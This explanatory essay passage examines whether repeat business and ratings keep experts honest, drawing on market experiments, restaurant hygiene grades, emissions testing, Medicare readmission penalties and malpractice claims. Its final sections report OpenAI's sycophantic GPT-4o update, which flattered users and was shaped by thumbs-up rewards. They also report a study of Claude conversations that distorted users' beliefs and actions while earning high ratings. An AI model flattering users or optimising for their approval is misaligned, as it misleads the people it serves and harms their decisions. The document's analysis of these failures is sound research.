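The experiment was also a hard test for reputation. Dulleck and colleagues had predicted that reputation alone would make no difference, because everyone knew that the market would close after round 16. Even without that argument, sellers had little future business to protect. At the most common prices, 6 points for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, an honest seller would make an average of 3 points per trade, 1.4 more than by not trading. Undertreating a customer saved 4 points. Because the computer matched people at random, a seller could expect to meet the same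 customer in only a quarter of the remaining rounds. From the fifth round onwards, those meetings were worth less than 4 points in total, so undertreating was more profitable even if the customer would never trade with that seller again.

The same reasoning may explain why reputation reduced overcharging, which is hard to detect, but not undertreatment. The two prices differed by about 2.5 points on average, so a seller gave up less by charging honestly than by providing the expensive treatment.

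Detection probably mattered too. A seller who always provided the cheap treatment gave customers no reason to complain in the half of cases where the problem was minor. Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran ran similar experiments in which buyers always discovered poor quality, and they found large benefits from reputation. Dulleck and colleagues suggest this difference as one possible explanation for their weaker result. The comparison supports the role of p in the inequality, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

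Lower prices can weaken the restraint that reputation places on experts by reducing v. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment by Mimra and colleagues in which sellers undertreated and overcharged more under price competition than under fixed prices. Customers were also more forgiving of undertreatment when sellers competed on price.

Even in the version without safeguards or reputation, 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds. A study that only counted honest experts among those with regular customers would wrongly attribute such honesty to the fear of losing those customers. Measuring restraint requires comparing these experts with similar ones who have less to lose.

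### Restaurants before and after public grades

Los Angeles allowed such a comparison when it began publishing restaurant hygiene grades. Diners rarely see the kitchen, and those who fall ill may not know which meal was responsible. Jin and Leslie used 127,111 inspections of 24,304 restaurants between July 1995 and December 1998. Inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100, but until 1998 customers almost never saw the scores. Violations carried no fines, and a restaurant could score just above 60 indefinitely without a penalty.

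In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurants. Two months later, inspectors began issuing grade cards for restaurants to display near the entrance, with an A for scores above 90, a B for the 80s and a C for the 70s. Jin and Leslie reasoned that customers learn little from a card if they already know how clean the restaurant is. So if reputation had been keeping some restaurants clean, those restaurants should have improved least after grading began.

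A customer who has a bad meal at one branch of a restaurant chain may avoid the others, so even a branch with few regulars can lose the company a lot of business. Before the cards, chain restaurants scored significantly higher than independent ones. Afterwards, the gap shrank by about half.

Franchises provide a sharper test because an individual owner runs the branch under the chain's name. The owner keeps all the money saved on cleaning, which is g in the inequality, but bears only part of the future loss because other branches share the damage to the chain's reputation. Before the cards, franchised branches scored about one point lower than company-owned branches. At Burger King the gap was 4.89 points before the cards and 0.1 after.

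This is good evidence that reputation had an effect. Branches of the same chain probably face similar cleaning costs whoever owns them, and a permanent difference in management would not have disappeared when the cards went up. Jin and Leslie also found that clean and dirty restaurants clustered by area, and that the ranking of areas changed significantly after the cards. They argue that customers in some areas had been better informed, for example because more of them were regulars. This inference is less direct because it depends on assumptions about how the areas would otherwise have compared.

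But reputation alone had left about three-quarters of restaurants below A-grade standard before the cards were introduced. The average score then rose from 76.8 to 89.6, partly because inspectors could no longer deduct up to 25 points for their general impression after July 1997. Jin and Leslie adjust for this change. In earlier work, they estimated that the cards reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. The television report may also have made diners and owners more careful, but it would not by itself explain why the gap between franchised and company-owned branches closed.

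The cards worked partly because people could see a restaurant's grade before ever eating there and decide to go elsewhere, so owners could lose customers they had never served.

### When customers reward the wrong result

The threat of losing returning customers can be a strong incentive and still produce bad results. California required most drivers to get an emissions certificate every two years, and private garages did the inspections. Garages could also sell repairs to drivers whose cars failed, so they had a reason to fail cars that met the standard. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2002) found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

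In a 2001 draft of the paper, Hubbard estimated that failing one more car a month would eventually cost the average garage $97.69 in monthly inspection revenue and $46.71 in inspection profit. On these figures, being stricter would be profitable only if the garage earned more than about $47 in repair profit from each extra failure.

The threat worked, but it encouraged garages to be too lenient. Hubbard's earlier research compared private inspections with roadside tests by state officials, allowing for differences between the cars. Private inspectors reduced the share of cars that failed from about 40% to about 20%. They could, for instance, warm up a car before measuring its exhaust or be generous when checking the equipment under the bonnet. But new-car dealers were no more lenient than the state when a warranty covered the repairs, so the driver would not have to pay.

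Motorists therefore got what they wanted, and other people breathed the pollution. Unlike an unnecessary repair, a failed test is immediately obvious to the customer, who can easily try another garage two years later. All the conditions that make repeat custom powerful were present, but repeat custom measured whether the driver had avoided a repair bill, when the test was meant to find polluting cars.

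Hubbard found that drivers behaved as if they believed that garages differed greatly in leniency but had little information about which ones were lenient. The data did not fit the explanation that drivers switched garages because a failure had taught them something about their car, or a simple rule of always returning after a pass and never after a failure. In a study cited by Rasch and Waibel, Bennett and colleagues similarly found that more competition among emissions testers led to more fraud, because a driver who disliked one garage's standards could find another.

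### Where repeat custom can be trusted

In their review, Balafoutas and Kerschbamer found no systematic effect of reputation on fraud in credence goods markets. That overall finding covers very different situations. Repeat business can curb gaming when customers notice bad work, buy often and can easily go elsewhere. Reputation also helped in restaurant chains, where one bad branch could lose customers for the others. Reputation does little to prevent an unnecessary repair that leaves the car running well, and it is weak when the seller has few future sales to lose. Repeat business encourages gaming when customers return for something that the service ought to refuse them.

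Economists have also proposed that reputation can do harm when an honest mechanic, afraid of looking like a cheat, avoids recommending an expensive repair that a car needs. Grosskopf and Sarin found hardly any sign of this in laboratory experiments, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, though the benefits of reputation were also smaller than theory predicted. The emissions tests are much stronger evidence that repeat business can do harm.

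Sharing customers' opinions more widely does not necessarily restrain experts. A rating platform can warn people about a garage whose repairs fail, but buyers who are satisfied with coolers they didn't need will recommend the garage that sold them. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* notes that few studies have measured whether online information gets buyers better treatment. What return rates on eBay and retention in AI products show also depends on what the people who come back were able to judge.

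Publishing an independent measurement can also help or harm, depending on what customers want from it. Diners used hygiene grades to find cleaner restaurants. California's regulators kept garages' failure rates from being published, and drivers could have used those figures to find the garages most likely to pass a polluting car.

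## Readmissions and malpractice claims as checks on medicine

American medicine has two late signals with financial consequences, readmission penalties and malpractice claims. Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers most Americans aged 65 and over, imposes the penalties. Both signals add the most information where patients' ratings miss something, so it helps to know first whether the hospitals and doctors that patients rate highly also get better results.

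### Do satisfied patients come back less often?

In *Relationship Between Patient Satisfaction With Inpatient Care and Hospital Readmission*, Boulding, Glickman and colleagues (2011) scored hospitals on their patients' overall satisfaction and on how well staff had prepared patients to go home. They compared these scores with how many patients treated for a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia returned within 30 days, adjusting for how often each hospital followed clinical guidelines and for features such as its size. The sample ranged from 1,798 to 2,562 hospitals, depending on the illness.

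Hospitals that patients rated higher had fewer readmissions. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile on patient satisfaction was associated with 3% lower odds of readmission for heart attack and pneumonia, and 4% lower odds for heart failure. About 20% of patients returned on average, so this is around five fewer readmissions per 1,000 patients. The same move on guideline scores was associated with a smaller reduction, so satisfaction was the better guide to readmissions. Overall satisfaction depended much more on how nurses communicated than on cleanliness or noise.

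These are averages for whole hospitals. The survey covered patients with all kinds of illness, and most of the period over which readmissions were counted came before the year in which patients gave the ratings. Boulding and colleagues reply that a hospital's scores barely change from one year to the next (the correlation was 0.86). But a well-staffed hospital could have both happy patients and few readmissions even if no individual patient's rating predicted whether that patient would be readmitted.

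Patients may also give low ratings because they had to come back. Siddiqui, Berry and colleagues (2018), in *Does Patient Experience Predict 30-Day Readmission?*, checked the dates on ten years of surveys from one academic hospital. Among the 4,707 respondents who were readmitted within 30 days, the median readmission came 10 days after discharge and the median survey response came 33 days after. Only 15.8% answered before their readmission. Of these patients, 79.3% rated the hospital 9 or 10, compared with 76.1% of patients who never returned and 73.1% of those who answered after a readmission. Those who answered after a readmission also gave lower marks for noise and cleanliness during the first stay, although patients were instructed to ignore any other stay.

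This reversal probably can't explain the whole difference between hospitals. If a readmission lowers the chance of a top rating by three percentage points, a hospital that readmits 20% of its patients instead of 18% would lose only 0.06 percentage points from its share of top ratings. Siddiqui and colleagues also had just 746 early respondents, so they could have missed a modest link between early responses and readmission.

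Other studies of individual patients have had conflicting results. MDLinx's *High patient satisfaction and better communication may reduce hospital readmissions* describes a survey of 846 patients, 201 of whom had an unplanned readmission within 30 days. Patients who were "very satisfied" were 39% less likely to be readmitted. *Relationship between patient experience and hospital readmission* linked 1,746 survey responses to hospital records and found similar readmission rates among patients who gave high and low ratings, but those rates included planned admissions.

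The wording of the question also affects how well patients' answers predict readmission. Watson, Marashi-Pour and colleagues (2022), in *Patient-reported experiences and outcomes following hospital care*, asked Australian patients with chronic lung disease whether their treatment had helped. Of those who answered "not at all", 28% returned to hospital within 90 days, compared with 15% of those who answered "definitely". This question may have predicted readmission relatively well because a patient who still cannot breathe properly is reporting a symptom as well as an opinion.

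### Why satisfied patients appeared to die sooner

Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, found almost the opposite. They used a national survey that followed 51,946 adults for two years, and measured satisfaction in the first year with five questions about patients' doctors and care. Compared with the least satisfied quarter, the most satisfied quarter had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission in the second year and 8.8% higher total spending (95% interval 1.6% to 16.6%), but were slightly less likely to visit an emergency department. In a subsample of 36,428 people followed for 3.9 years on average, the most satisfied had a 26% higher risk of death (5% to 53%).

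Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors may please patients, and so earn higher ratings, by agreeing to tests and drugs that do little good and occasionally cause harm. They cite earlier research in which doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to order scans for new back pain. But their own data don't record what patients asked for or whether treatments were needed.

The pattern of deaths fits this explanation poorly. If pleasing patients harmed them, the risk of death would probably have risen with each quarter of satisfaction, but the two middle quarters had risks only 8% and 2% above the least satisfied, and neither difference was statistically significant. *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* used the same survey to separate deaths that good medical care can prevent from those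 it cannot. The association between satisfaction and death was significant only for deaths that care could not have prevented, which suggests that satisfied patients had more serious illnesses. More than half of respondents also moved to a different satisfaction quarter within a year, so one rating is weak evidence about several years of care.

Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, repeated the test with 92,952 people, of whom 907 died. After adjusting for age, income and other social characteristics, they found that the most satisfied quarter had 9% lower odds of death than the least satisfied, a difference that could be due to chance. When they also adjusted for patients' reports of their own health, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds (25% to 98%). Which result to rely on depends on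 whether adjusting for self-reported health makes the comparison fairer.

Adjusting for self-reported health might instead create an association between satisfaction and death. Suppose two patients have equally serious heart disease. A cheerful one calls her health "good" and gives her doctor a 10, while a gloomy one calls his health "fair" and gives his doctor a 6. The adjustment compares the cheerful patient with a gloomy patient who also answered "good" and is probably healthier than she is. Satisfied patients would then seem to die more often even if every doctor had behaved identically. Jerant and colleagues then adjusted for diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital use, and the association remained. This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, but a count of diagnoses does not measure how severe each one is.

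Boulding and Fenton's results can therefore both be right. Boulding's team compared hospitals' readmissions within a month, whereas Fenton's compared individual people's outcomes over several years. Neither result shows that pleasing a patient causes the later outcome. Hospital managers can learn a little about readmissions from ratings, but ratings cannot replace readmission data.

### How Medicare turns readmissions into a penalty

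Medicare began cutting payments for excess readmissions in October 2012. For each of the six conditions and procedures in the programme, CMS calculates:

Excess readmission ratio = predicted readmission rate / expected readmission rate

The predicted rate reflects the hospital's performance with its own mix of patients. The expected rate is what an average hospital would have had with the same patients. Sicker patients raise the expected rate, so a hospital doesn't automatically lose money by treating them.

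Since fiscal 2019, CMS has compared hospitals with others that have a similar share of patients poor enough to qualify for Medicaid as well. The California Hospital Association's *Readmissions Program Analysis Description* sets out the next step, which compares the hospital's ratio with the median of its group and multiplies the difference by the condition's share of the hospital's payments. Leaving out a small scaling factor that keeps total penalties constant, the calculation is:

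Payment cut = sum of [condition's share of payments × (hospital's ratio − group median)]

Only readmission ratios above the median count toward the penalty, so a hospital's good results for knee replacements cannot offset bad ones for pneumonia. CMS caps the total penalty at 3% and applies it to the base payment for every Medicare patient the hospital treats that year.

A hypothetical hospital receives $100 million in base payments, including $5 million for 500 pneumonia patients. Its predicted readmission rate for pneumonia is 17.6% and its expected rate is 16%, a ratio of 1.10. The median ratio in its group is 1, so the hospital loses 5% × 0.10 = 0.5% of its payments, or $500,000. That is $62,500 for each of the eight readmissions above the expected number, more than six times the $10,000 that Medicare pays for a pneumonia stay.

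The true incentive is weaker than this because the statistical model pulls extreme predicted rates towards the average, and because a hospital that prevents a readmission loses the payment for that stay. The incentive can be stronger for surgery. MedPAC's *Report to the Congress* (2018), by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, notes that the formula uses the payment for the first stay, which for an operation can be much larger than the payment for the readmission. Under either calculation, a hospital above the median has a good reason both to prevent readmissions and to avoid recording them.

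### What happened to readmission rates

Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues (2016), in *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, followed 3,387 hospitals from October 2007 to May 2015. Readmission rates, adjusted for patients' illnesses, fell from 21.5% to 17.8% for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, the first three conditions for which Medicare penalised readmissions. For other conditions, they fell from 15.3% to 13.1%.

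The table gives the change per month, in percentage points. The middle period runs from the law's passage to the first penalties. In an observation stay, a hospital keeps a patient for monitoring or treatment without formally admitting them. Medicare does not count this as a readmission.

| Outcome within 30 days | Before the law | Law passed, no penalties yet | Penalties in force |
|---|---|---|---|
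| Readmissions, penalised conditions | −0.017 | −0.103 | −0.005 |
| Readmissions, other conditions | −0.008 | −0.061 | −0.004 |
| Observation stays, penalised conditions | +0.020 | +0.025 | +0.033 |
| Observation stays, other conditions | +0.021 | +0.021 | +0.023 |

Most of the fall came before any hospital had paid a penalty. A forward-looking hospital would have acted early, since the penalties are based on earlier years' discharges. The timing also means that other changes in American hospitals between 2010 and 2012 could have contributed. Allowing for the trend in readmissions for the other conditions leaves an extra fall of about one percentage point over the 30 months. This figure would understate the effect of the penalties if hospitals improved discharge for all patients.

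Hospitals could game the measure by relabelling readmissions as observation stays, but this is probably not the main reason readmissions fell. In *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, a letter about Zuckerman and colleagues' study, Woolhandler, Himmelstein and colleagues (2016) contrasted the 3.7-point fall in readmissions with a 2.1-point rise in observation stays. If every extra observation stay had replaced a readmission, relabelling would account for more than half of the fall. But Zuckerman and colleagues found that observation stays had been rising at nearly the same rate before the law, and for conditions that carried no penalty. They also found that hospitals with bigger increases in observation stays did not have bigger falls in readmissions.

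Medicare's readmission measure still misses some returns to the hospital. *Hospital Revisits Within 30 Days After Discharge for Medical Conditions*, a 2019 analysis of Medicare patients between 2012 and 2015, counted readmissions together with observation stays and emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Total returns rose over the period because observation stays and emergency visits increased by more than readmissions fell. The measure also leaves out patients whose first stay was for observation. Healthcare Dive reports that returns among these patients rose from 10.9% to 14.8%, while readmissions among formally admitted patients fell from 17.8% to 15.5%.

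### Better care, fuller records or fewer admissions?

A hospital can lower its ratio of actual to expected readmissions without changing anyone's care by recording more of its patients' existing conditions. If it has 20 readmissions and 20 expected readmissions, its ratio is 1. If the added records raise the expected number to 22, the ratio falls to 0.91.

Hospitals could do this much more from January 2011, when CMS increased the number of secondary diagnoses it accepted on a claim. *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* found that patients' recorded severity of illness jumped immediately. The fuller records improved predictions of readmission by only about 1%.

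Ibrahim and colleagues (2018), in *Association of Coded Severity With Readmission Reduction After the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, attributed a substantial part of the apparent fall in readmissions to such coding. In *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) found that allowing for the change in claim forms made the fall for penalised conditions 48% smaller. They also noted that penalised conditions had started with higher readmission rates, so the same proportional improvement would look larger in percentage points. In Zuckerman's figures, readmissions fell by 17% of their starting level for penalised conditions and by 14% for the others. After both corrections, Ody and colleagues could not distinguish the fall for penalised conditions from the falls in their comparison groups.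 They concluded that the programme either had no effect or reduced readmissions everywhere by about half as much as earlier studies had claimed.

Hospitals probably did much of this coding because the form had new spaces to fill in, not as a deliberate attempt to avoid penalties. If all hospitals filled them in equally, none would gain on its competitors. The extra diagnoses misled people evaluating the programme more than they helped any particular hospital.

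Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, reached a more favourable conclusion by comparing hospitals with stronger and weaker incentives to avoid the penalty. He estimated that hospitals' responses to the penalty explained two-thirds of the fall in readmissions. He attributed about half of the decrease to better care and the rest to hospitals admitting returning patients more selectively. By contrast, *Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* found that readmissions fell no faster where Medicare patients filled more of the beds. But that share is a rougher measure of a hospital's incentive than Gupta's, because a hospital with many Medicare patients faces no penalty if its ratio is below the median.

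Selective admission is the most worrying of these responses. Emergency doctors have to decide whether to readmit a breathless patient who left the ward twelve days ago. Sending the patient home with new tablets might be good medicine or might be dangerous, but the readmission rate falls either way, so researchers examined deaths.

### The dispute over deaths

Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2018) examined 8.3 million Medicare hospital stays in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. Among heart failure patients, the death rate within 30 days of discharge had already risen by 0.27 percentage points between the two periods before Congress announced the programme. It rose by 0.49 points after the announcement and by another 0.52 after the penalties began. The death rate after pneumonia also rose faster than before, while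 the rate after heart attacks fell when the programme was announced. The increases for heart failure and pneumonia came mainly from patients who died without being readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning away people who needed care.

Two details weaken that interpretation. The heart failure trend began before the programme. When Wadhera and colleagues counted all deaths within 45 days of the original admission, the start of the penalties was not associated with a significant increase for any of the three conditions. A hospital will have more deaths after discharge without more deaths overall if it keeps more very ill patients alive until discharge, or discharges dying patients to hospice sooner.

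Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) used similar Medicare data in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization*, but looked for a change in the monthly trend in deaths when the programme was announced or when penalties began. They found no increase associated with either. Gupta found that heart attack deaths fell in response to the penalty. The evidence does not establish that the programme killed people, though it does not rule out harm to some heart failure or pneumonia patients that improvements elsewhere would hide.

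The programme therefore gives mixed evidence for the idea that a late signal can itself be gamed once it becomes a target. Some of the apparent improvement came from paperwork and decisions about whom to admit, but some probably came from better care, such as clearer instructions and earlier follow-up appointments. Using a late signal did not prevent gaming, but keeping a patient well for 30 days is harder for a hospital than leaving a good impression on the day of discharge.

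### How often a negligent injury leads to a claim

A malpractice claim usually concerns one patient's treatment, so it should be easier to trace to a particular decision than a hospital's readmission rate is. In the laboratory market described earlier, a duty to fix the problem worked much better than reputation, but that duty was perfectly enforced. A malpractice claim arises only if the patient notices the injury, suspects negligence and decides to sue.

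The Harvard Medical Practice Study reviewed the records of about 30,000 patients hospitalized in New York State in 1984. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and colleagues, 1991) then matched those patients to malpractice claims. Of the 280 patients with injuries that the reviewers attributed to negligence, eight had made a claim. Weighted to represent the whole state, the rate was 1.53% (95% interval 0 to 3.2%).

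New York as a whole had an estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, or about one claim for every 7.6 injuries. A negligently injured patient was much less likely to sue than this ratio suggests, because most of the claims in the sample came from patients whose records showed no negligent injury.

For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues had doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. The doctors found no verifiable injury in 3% of the claims, and an injury but no error in another 37%. Insurers paid compensation in 73% of the claims that involved an injury caused by error, and paid nothing in 72% of the others. Claims took an average of five years from injury to resolution, and one in three took six years or more.

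The two studies differ on how many claims have merit, but the New York reviewers looked for negligence in hospital records, whereas Studdert's reviewers looked for error using the insurers' files. Both found many claims against doctors who had apparently done nothing wrong. Such claims do little to discourage gaming, because doctors who never game a rating face them too. The additional risk that comes from gaming is what could restrain a doctor.

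That additional risk can be very small. Suppose a doctor prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic to please a patient, and one such prescription in 100 causes an injury that a reviewer would call negligent. The one in 100 is invented, while the other figures come from Localio's and Studdert's studies:

Chance of a claim = 0.01 × 0.0153 = 0.000153, or about 1 in 6,500 prescriptions

Chance of a paid claim = 0.000153 × 0.73 = 0.00011, or about 1 in 9,000 prescriptions

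Even if every such prescription caused a negligent injury, only about one in 65 would lead to a claim. Multiplying results from New York in 1984 by results from later insurance files gives a rough estimate, and patients with serious injuries are more likely to see a lawyer than those with trivial ones. At the top of Localio's interval, the chance of a claim would still be only about 1 in 3,100.

Rare punishments can deter if they are large enough. In the earlier inequality, G < F × A × D × L, these shares set the value of F × A. If pleasing each patient were worth $10 to the doctor, a claim would have to cost more than about $65,000 to make the prescription unprofitable, even before discounting for the five-year wait. Some malpractice payments are far larger, but liability insurers usually pay them, leaving the doctor with the stress, lost time and damage to reputation.

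### What doctors do when patients cannot sue

Doctors may fear lawsuits more than these odds justify, so researchers have to measure their behaviour directly. Frakes and Gruber (2019) did this in *Defensive Medicine* using a rule in the American military health system. Active-duty personnel could not sue for negligent care at military hospitals, but their family members could, and everyone could sue over care at civilian hospitals.

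Frakes and Gruber used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which pushed patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their own health. Active-duty patients gained the right to sue when they moved, while their family members already had it. Comparing how treatment changed in the two groups therefore helps to isolate the effect of liability. Simply comparing active-duty patients with their families would mix the effect of the legal rule with differences in age and health, and people who choose a military hospital may also differ from those who go elsewhere.

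They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. If this is right, the threat of a lawsuit changes what doctors do, but much of the change is extra care with no detectable benefit. That makes malpractice law a poor check on doctors who overtreat patients to please them, since an unnecessary scan may both satisfy the patient and make the doctor feel safer from a lawsuit. Liability is better suited to discouraging doctors from reassuring patients who need treatment, because the missed illness will eventually become apparent.

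None of these studies directly measures how much readmission penalties or malpractice claims kept doctors from gaming their ratings. The studies tracked readmissions, deaths, spending and claims, but not whether doctors chose treatments to raise their ratings. Researchers could use the military rule to test this more directly. They could give doctors a bonus for high patient ratings at some military hospitals but not others, then compare how many unnecessary antibiotics and scans the doctors ordered for patients who could sue and patients who could not.

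## Comparing ratings of AI answers with what happened afterwards

Hospitals know which patients came back, and universities know which students failed the next course, but an AI company usually knows only what a user typed and whether they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. If it tried to repeat the Air Force Academy's comparison for a chatbot, it would have the ratings but not the later results. The best-documented case so far is a failure that OpenAI noticed within days.

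### A flattering model that users liked

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI later wrote that the update had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each response on several signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and gives each signal a weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. With only two signals, a simplified version is:

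Total reward = (1 − w) × main reward + w × thumbs reward

As an invented example, suppose a candid answer scores 6 on the main reward and 4 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 4 and 9. If the main reward has a weight of 0.9 and thumbs ratings 0.1, the candid answer wins by 5.8 to 4.5. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 6.0 to 5.2. The order changes once the thumbs weight passes about 0.29, even though nobody has changed the main reward or decided to encourage flattery.

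OpenAI's update combined several changes, including a new feedback signal from users' thumbs ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early explanation was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's account includes no comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs signal, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed.

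The tests before release did not stop the update. OpenAI's standard test questions gave generally good results, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small group using the new model with those of other users. The small group seemed to like the new model, but the measures included thumbs ratings, so OpenAI was partly checking the model with the same kind of rating it had used in training. This is like judging a calculus professor by the exam the professor taught to. The tests also tracked how much people used the model, and flattery may make people more likely to return.

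Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the model because users had liked it. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The testers' warning was also an immediate judgement. They had not waited to see what happened to anyone who took the model's advice, but they knew OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave and were looking for faults. Someone who isn't being flattered can therefore sometimes recognise flattery straight away, without waiting for its consequences.

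### What made OpenAI withdraw it

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that once everyone had the update, users complained that the model had become obsequious. OpenAI spent two days watching early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

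OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably helped cause the failure, and complaints helped correct it. The complaints were also users' opinions, and they arrived only a few days after the release, when few of the people complaining could have known how the model's advice would turn out.

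The main difference between the ratings and the later complaints was that people had seen more of the model by the time they complained. A user who gets one enthusiastic reply about a business plan may be pleased and click the thumbs-up. After a weekend in which the model calls every plan brilliant, the same user may become suspicious. People also shared examples online, where strangers had no reason to enjoy ChatGPT's praise for somebody else's bad idea. OpenAI has not published evidence on whether repeated use or shared examples mattered more.

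The complaints reached OpenAI, but the training process received no information from them about which answers had been bad. OpenAI could replace the whole model without that information. This worked because the fault appeared suddenly and in many conversations. There would probably have been no public outcry if the model had given bad advice only about one rare illness, or had become slightly more flattering with each of five updates.

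OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight, to test for sycophancy before launches, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. Flattery should have less effect on long-term satisfaction than on thumbs-up ratings. But long-term satisfaction is still the user's opinion, and some users never discover that the advice was bad.

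### How people rated risky conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such users in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small model removed those that were plainly harmless, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one graded the rest on a four-level scale. On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's.

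The researchers looked for three ways in which a conversation might lead a user astray:

- It could distort the user's beliefs, for example if Claude confirmed an unfounded suspicion that colleagues were spying on the user.
- It could distort the user's value judgements, for example if the user let Claude decide whether a partner was a bad person.
- It could distort the user's actions, for example if the user sent a break-up message that Claude had written in full.

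Sharma and colleagues call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript can show that a user was at risk without showing what the user went on to believe or do. In some conversations, they also found signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user saying they had sent the message and regretted it.

The rates in the table come from the December conversations. The ratings come from a separate set of 563,612 conversations between October 2024 and November 2025 in which a user clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Overall, 79.8% of these ratings were positive. The column for risky conversations includes those with moderate or severe potential.

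| Type of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Ratings of risky conversations | Ratings where it seems to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% | Above average | Well below average |

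Severe cases involving beliefs were rare, occurring in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

Customers can notice when a repair fails but may never learn that a repair was unnecessary, and the last column shows a similar difference. People who had sent Claude's words to a partner or relative sometimes saw the damage quickly and wrote things such as "it wasn't me". People who had come to believe in a conspiracy against them mostly went on believing it. Some of them ended relationships or lost money as a result, yet thanked Claude for its help.

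### How much the ratings prove

The low ratings for regretted actions are partly a result of the method. Sharma and colleagues often identified these cases from regret expressed in the conversation, and a user who has just blamed Claude for a ruined friendship is unlikely to click the thumbs-up. Similarly, "you've opened my eyes" is a sign both that a user has adopted a belief and that they are pleased. The ratings show that disappointed users who come back give bad marks, but not what share of the people who were harmed ever became disappointed.

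The value judgement category is the least certain, because the December sample contained no detected case in which a value judgement was actually distorted. The category's rating may therefore rest on very few conversations.

Timing may also explain the high ratings for risky conversations. The share of positive ratings for all conversations rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Risky conversations became more common over the same period, especially after May 2025. A disproportionate share of them therefore came from months when users rated conversations more highly in general, but Sharma and colleagues compared their ratings with a single average for the whole period.

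The monthly figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. If risky conversations were twice as common from June 2025 onwards as before, timing alone would put their share of positive ratings at about 80.7%, roughly one point above the average. Timing could not raise that share above 83.7%, the highest monthly average. Comparing ratings within each month would show how much of the difference is due to timing. Signs of regretted actions also became more common, so timing does not explain their low ratings.

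Sharma and colleagues report that the pattern was consistent across subjects, which makes it easier to dismiss the explanation that people rate a chat about their relationship more warmly than a coding session. They also found that in months when mental health made up more of the rated conversations, a larger share of the rated conversations were risky (a correlation of 0.92). This correlation adds little evidence, because both figures were rising and any two rising series tend to correlate.

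The ratings come only from people who chose to click, and they may click mainly when an answer is unusually good or bad. The comparison is also between different conversations. Nobody knows how the user who got a risky answer would have rated a more careful one, or how that user would have rated the same answer a month later. In their simulated shop, Liang and colleagues did get ratings from the same people before and after an outcome, and the ratings fell once buyers learned what they had bought.

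### Does a reward model have the same preference?

A company can train an AI on a reward model's scores instead of directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained with Anthropic's usual method to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations in which a user invited Claude to go too far, for instance by asking it to make a personal decision. Claude produced up to 32 answers to each, and the reward model selected the one it scored highest.

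The more candidate answers there are to choose from, the more the reward model's scores influence which one is selected. If the model had favoured disempowering answers, their share should have risen as the number of candidates grew, but it hardly changed. This reward model was therefore better than the thumbs data might suggest, but it did little to discourage disempowering answers.

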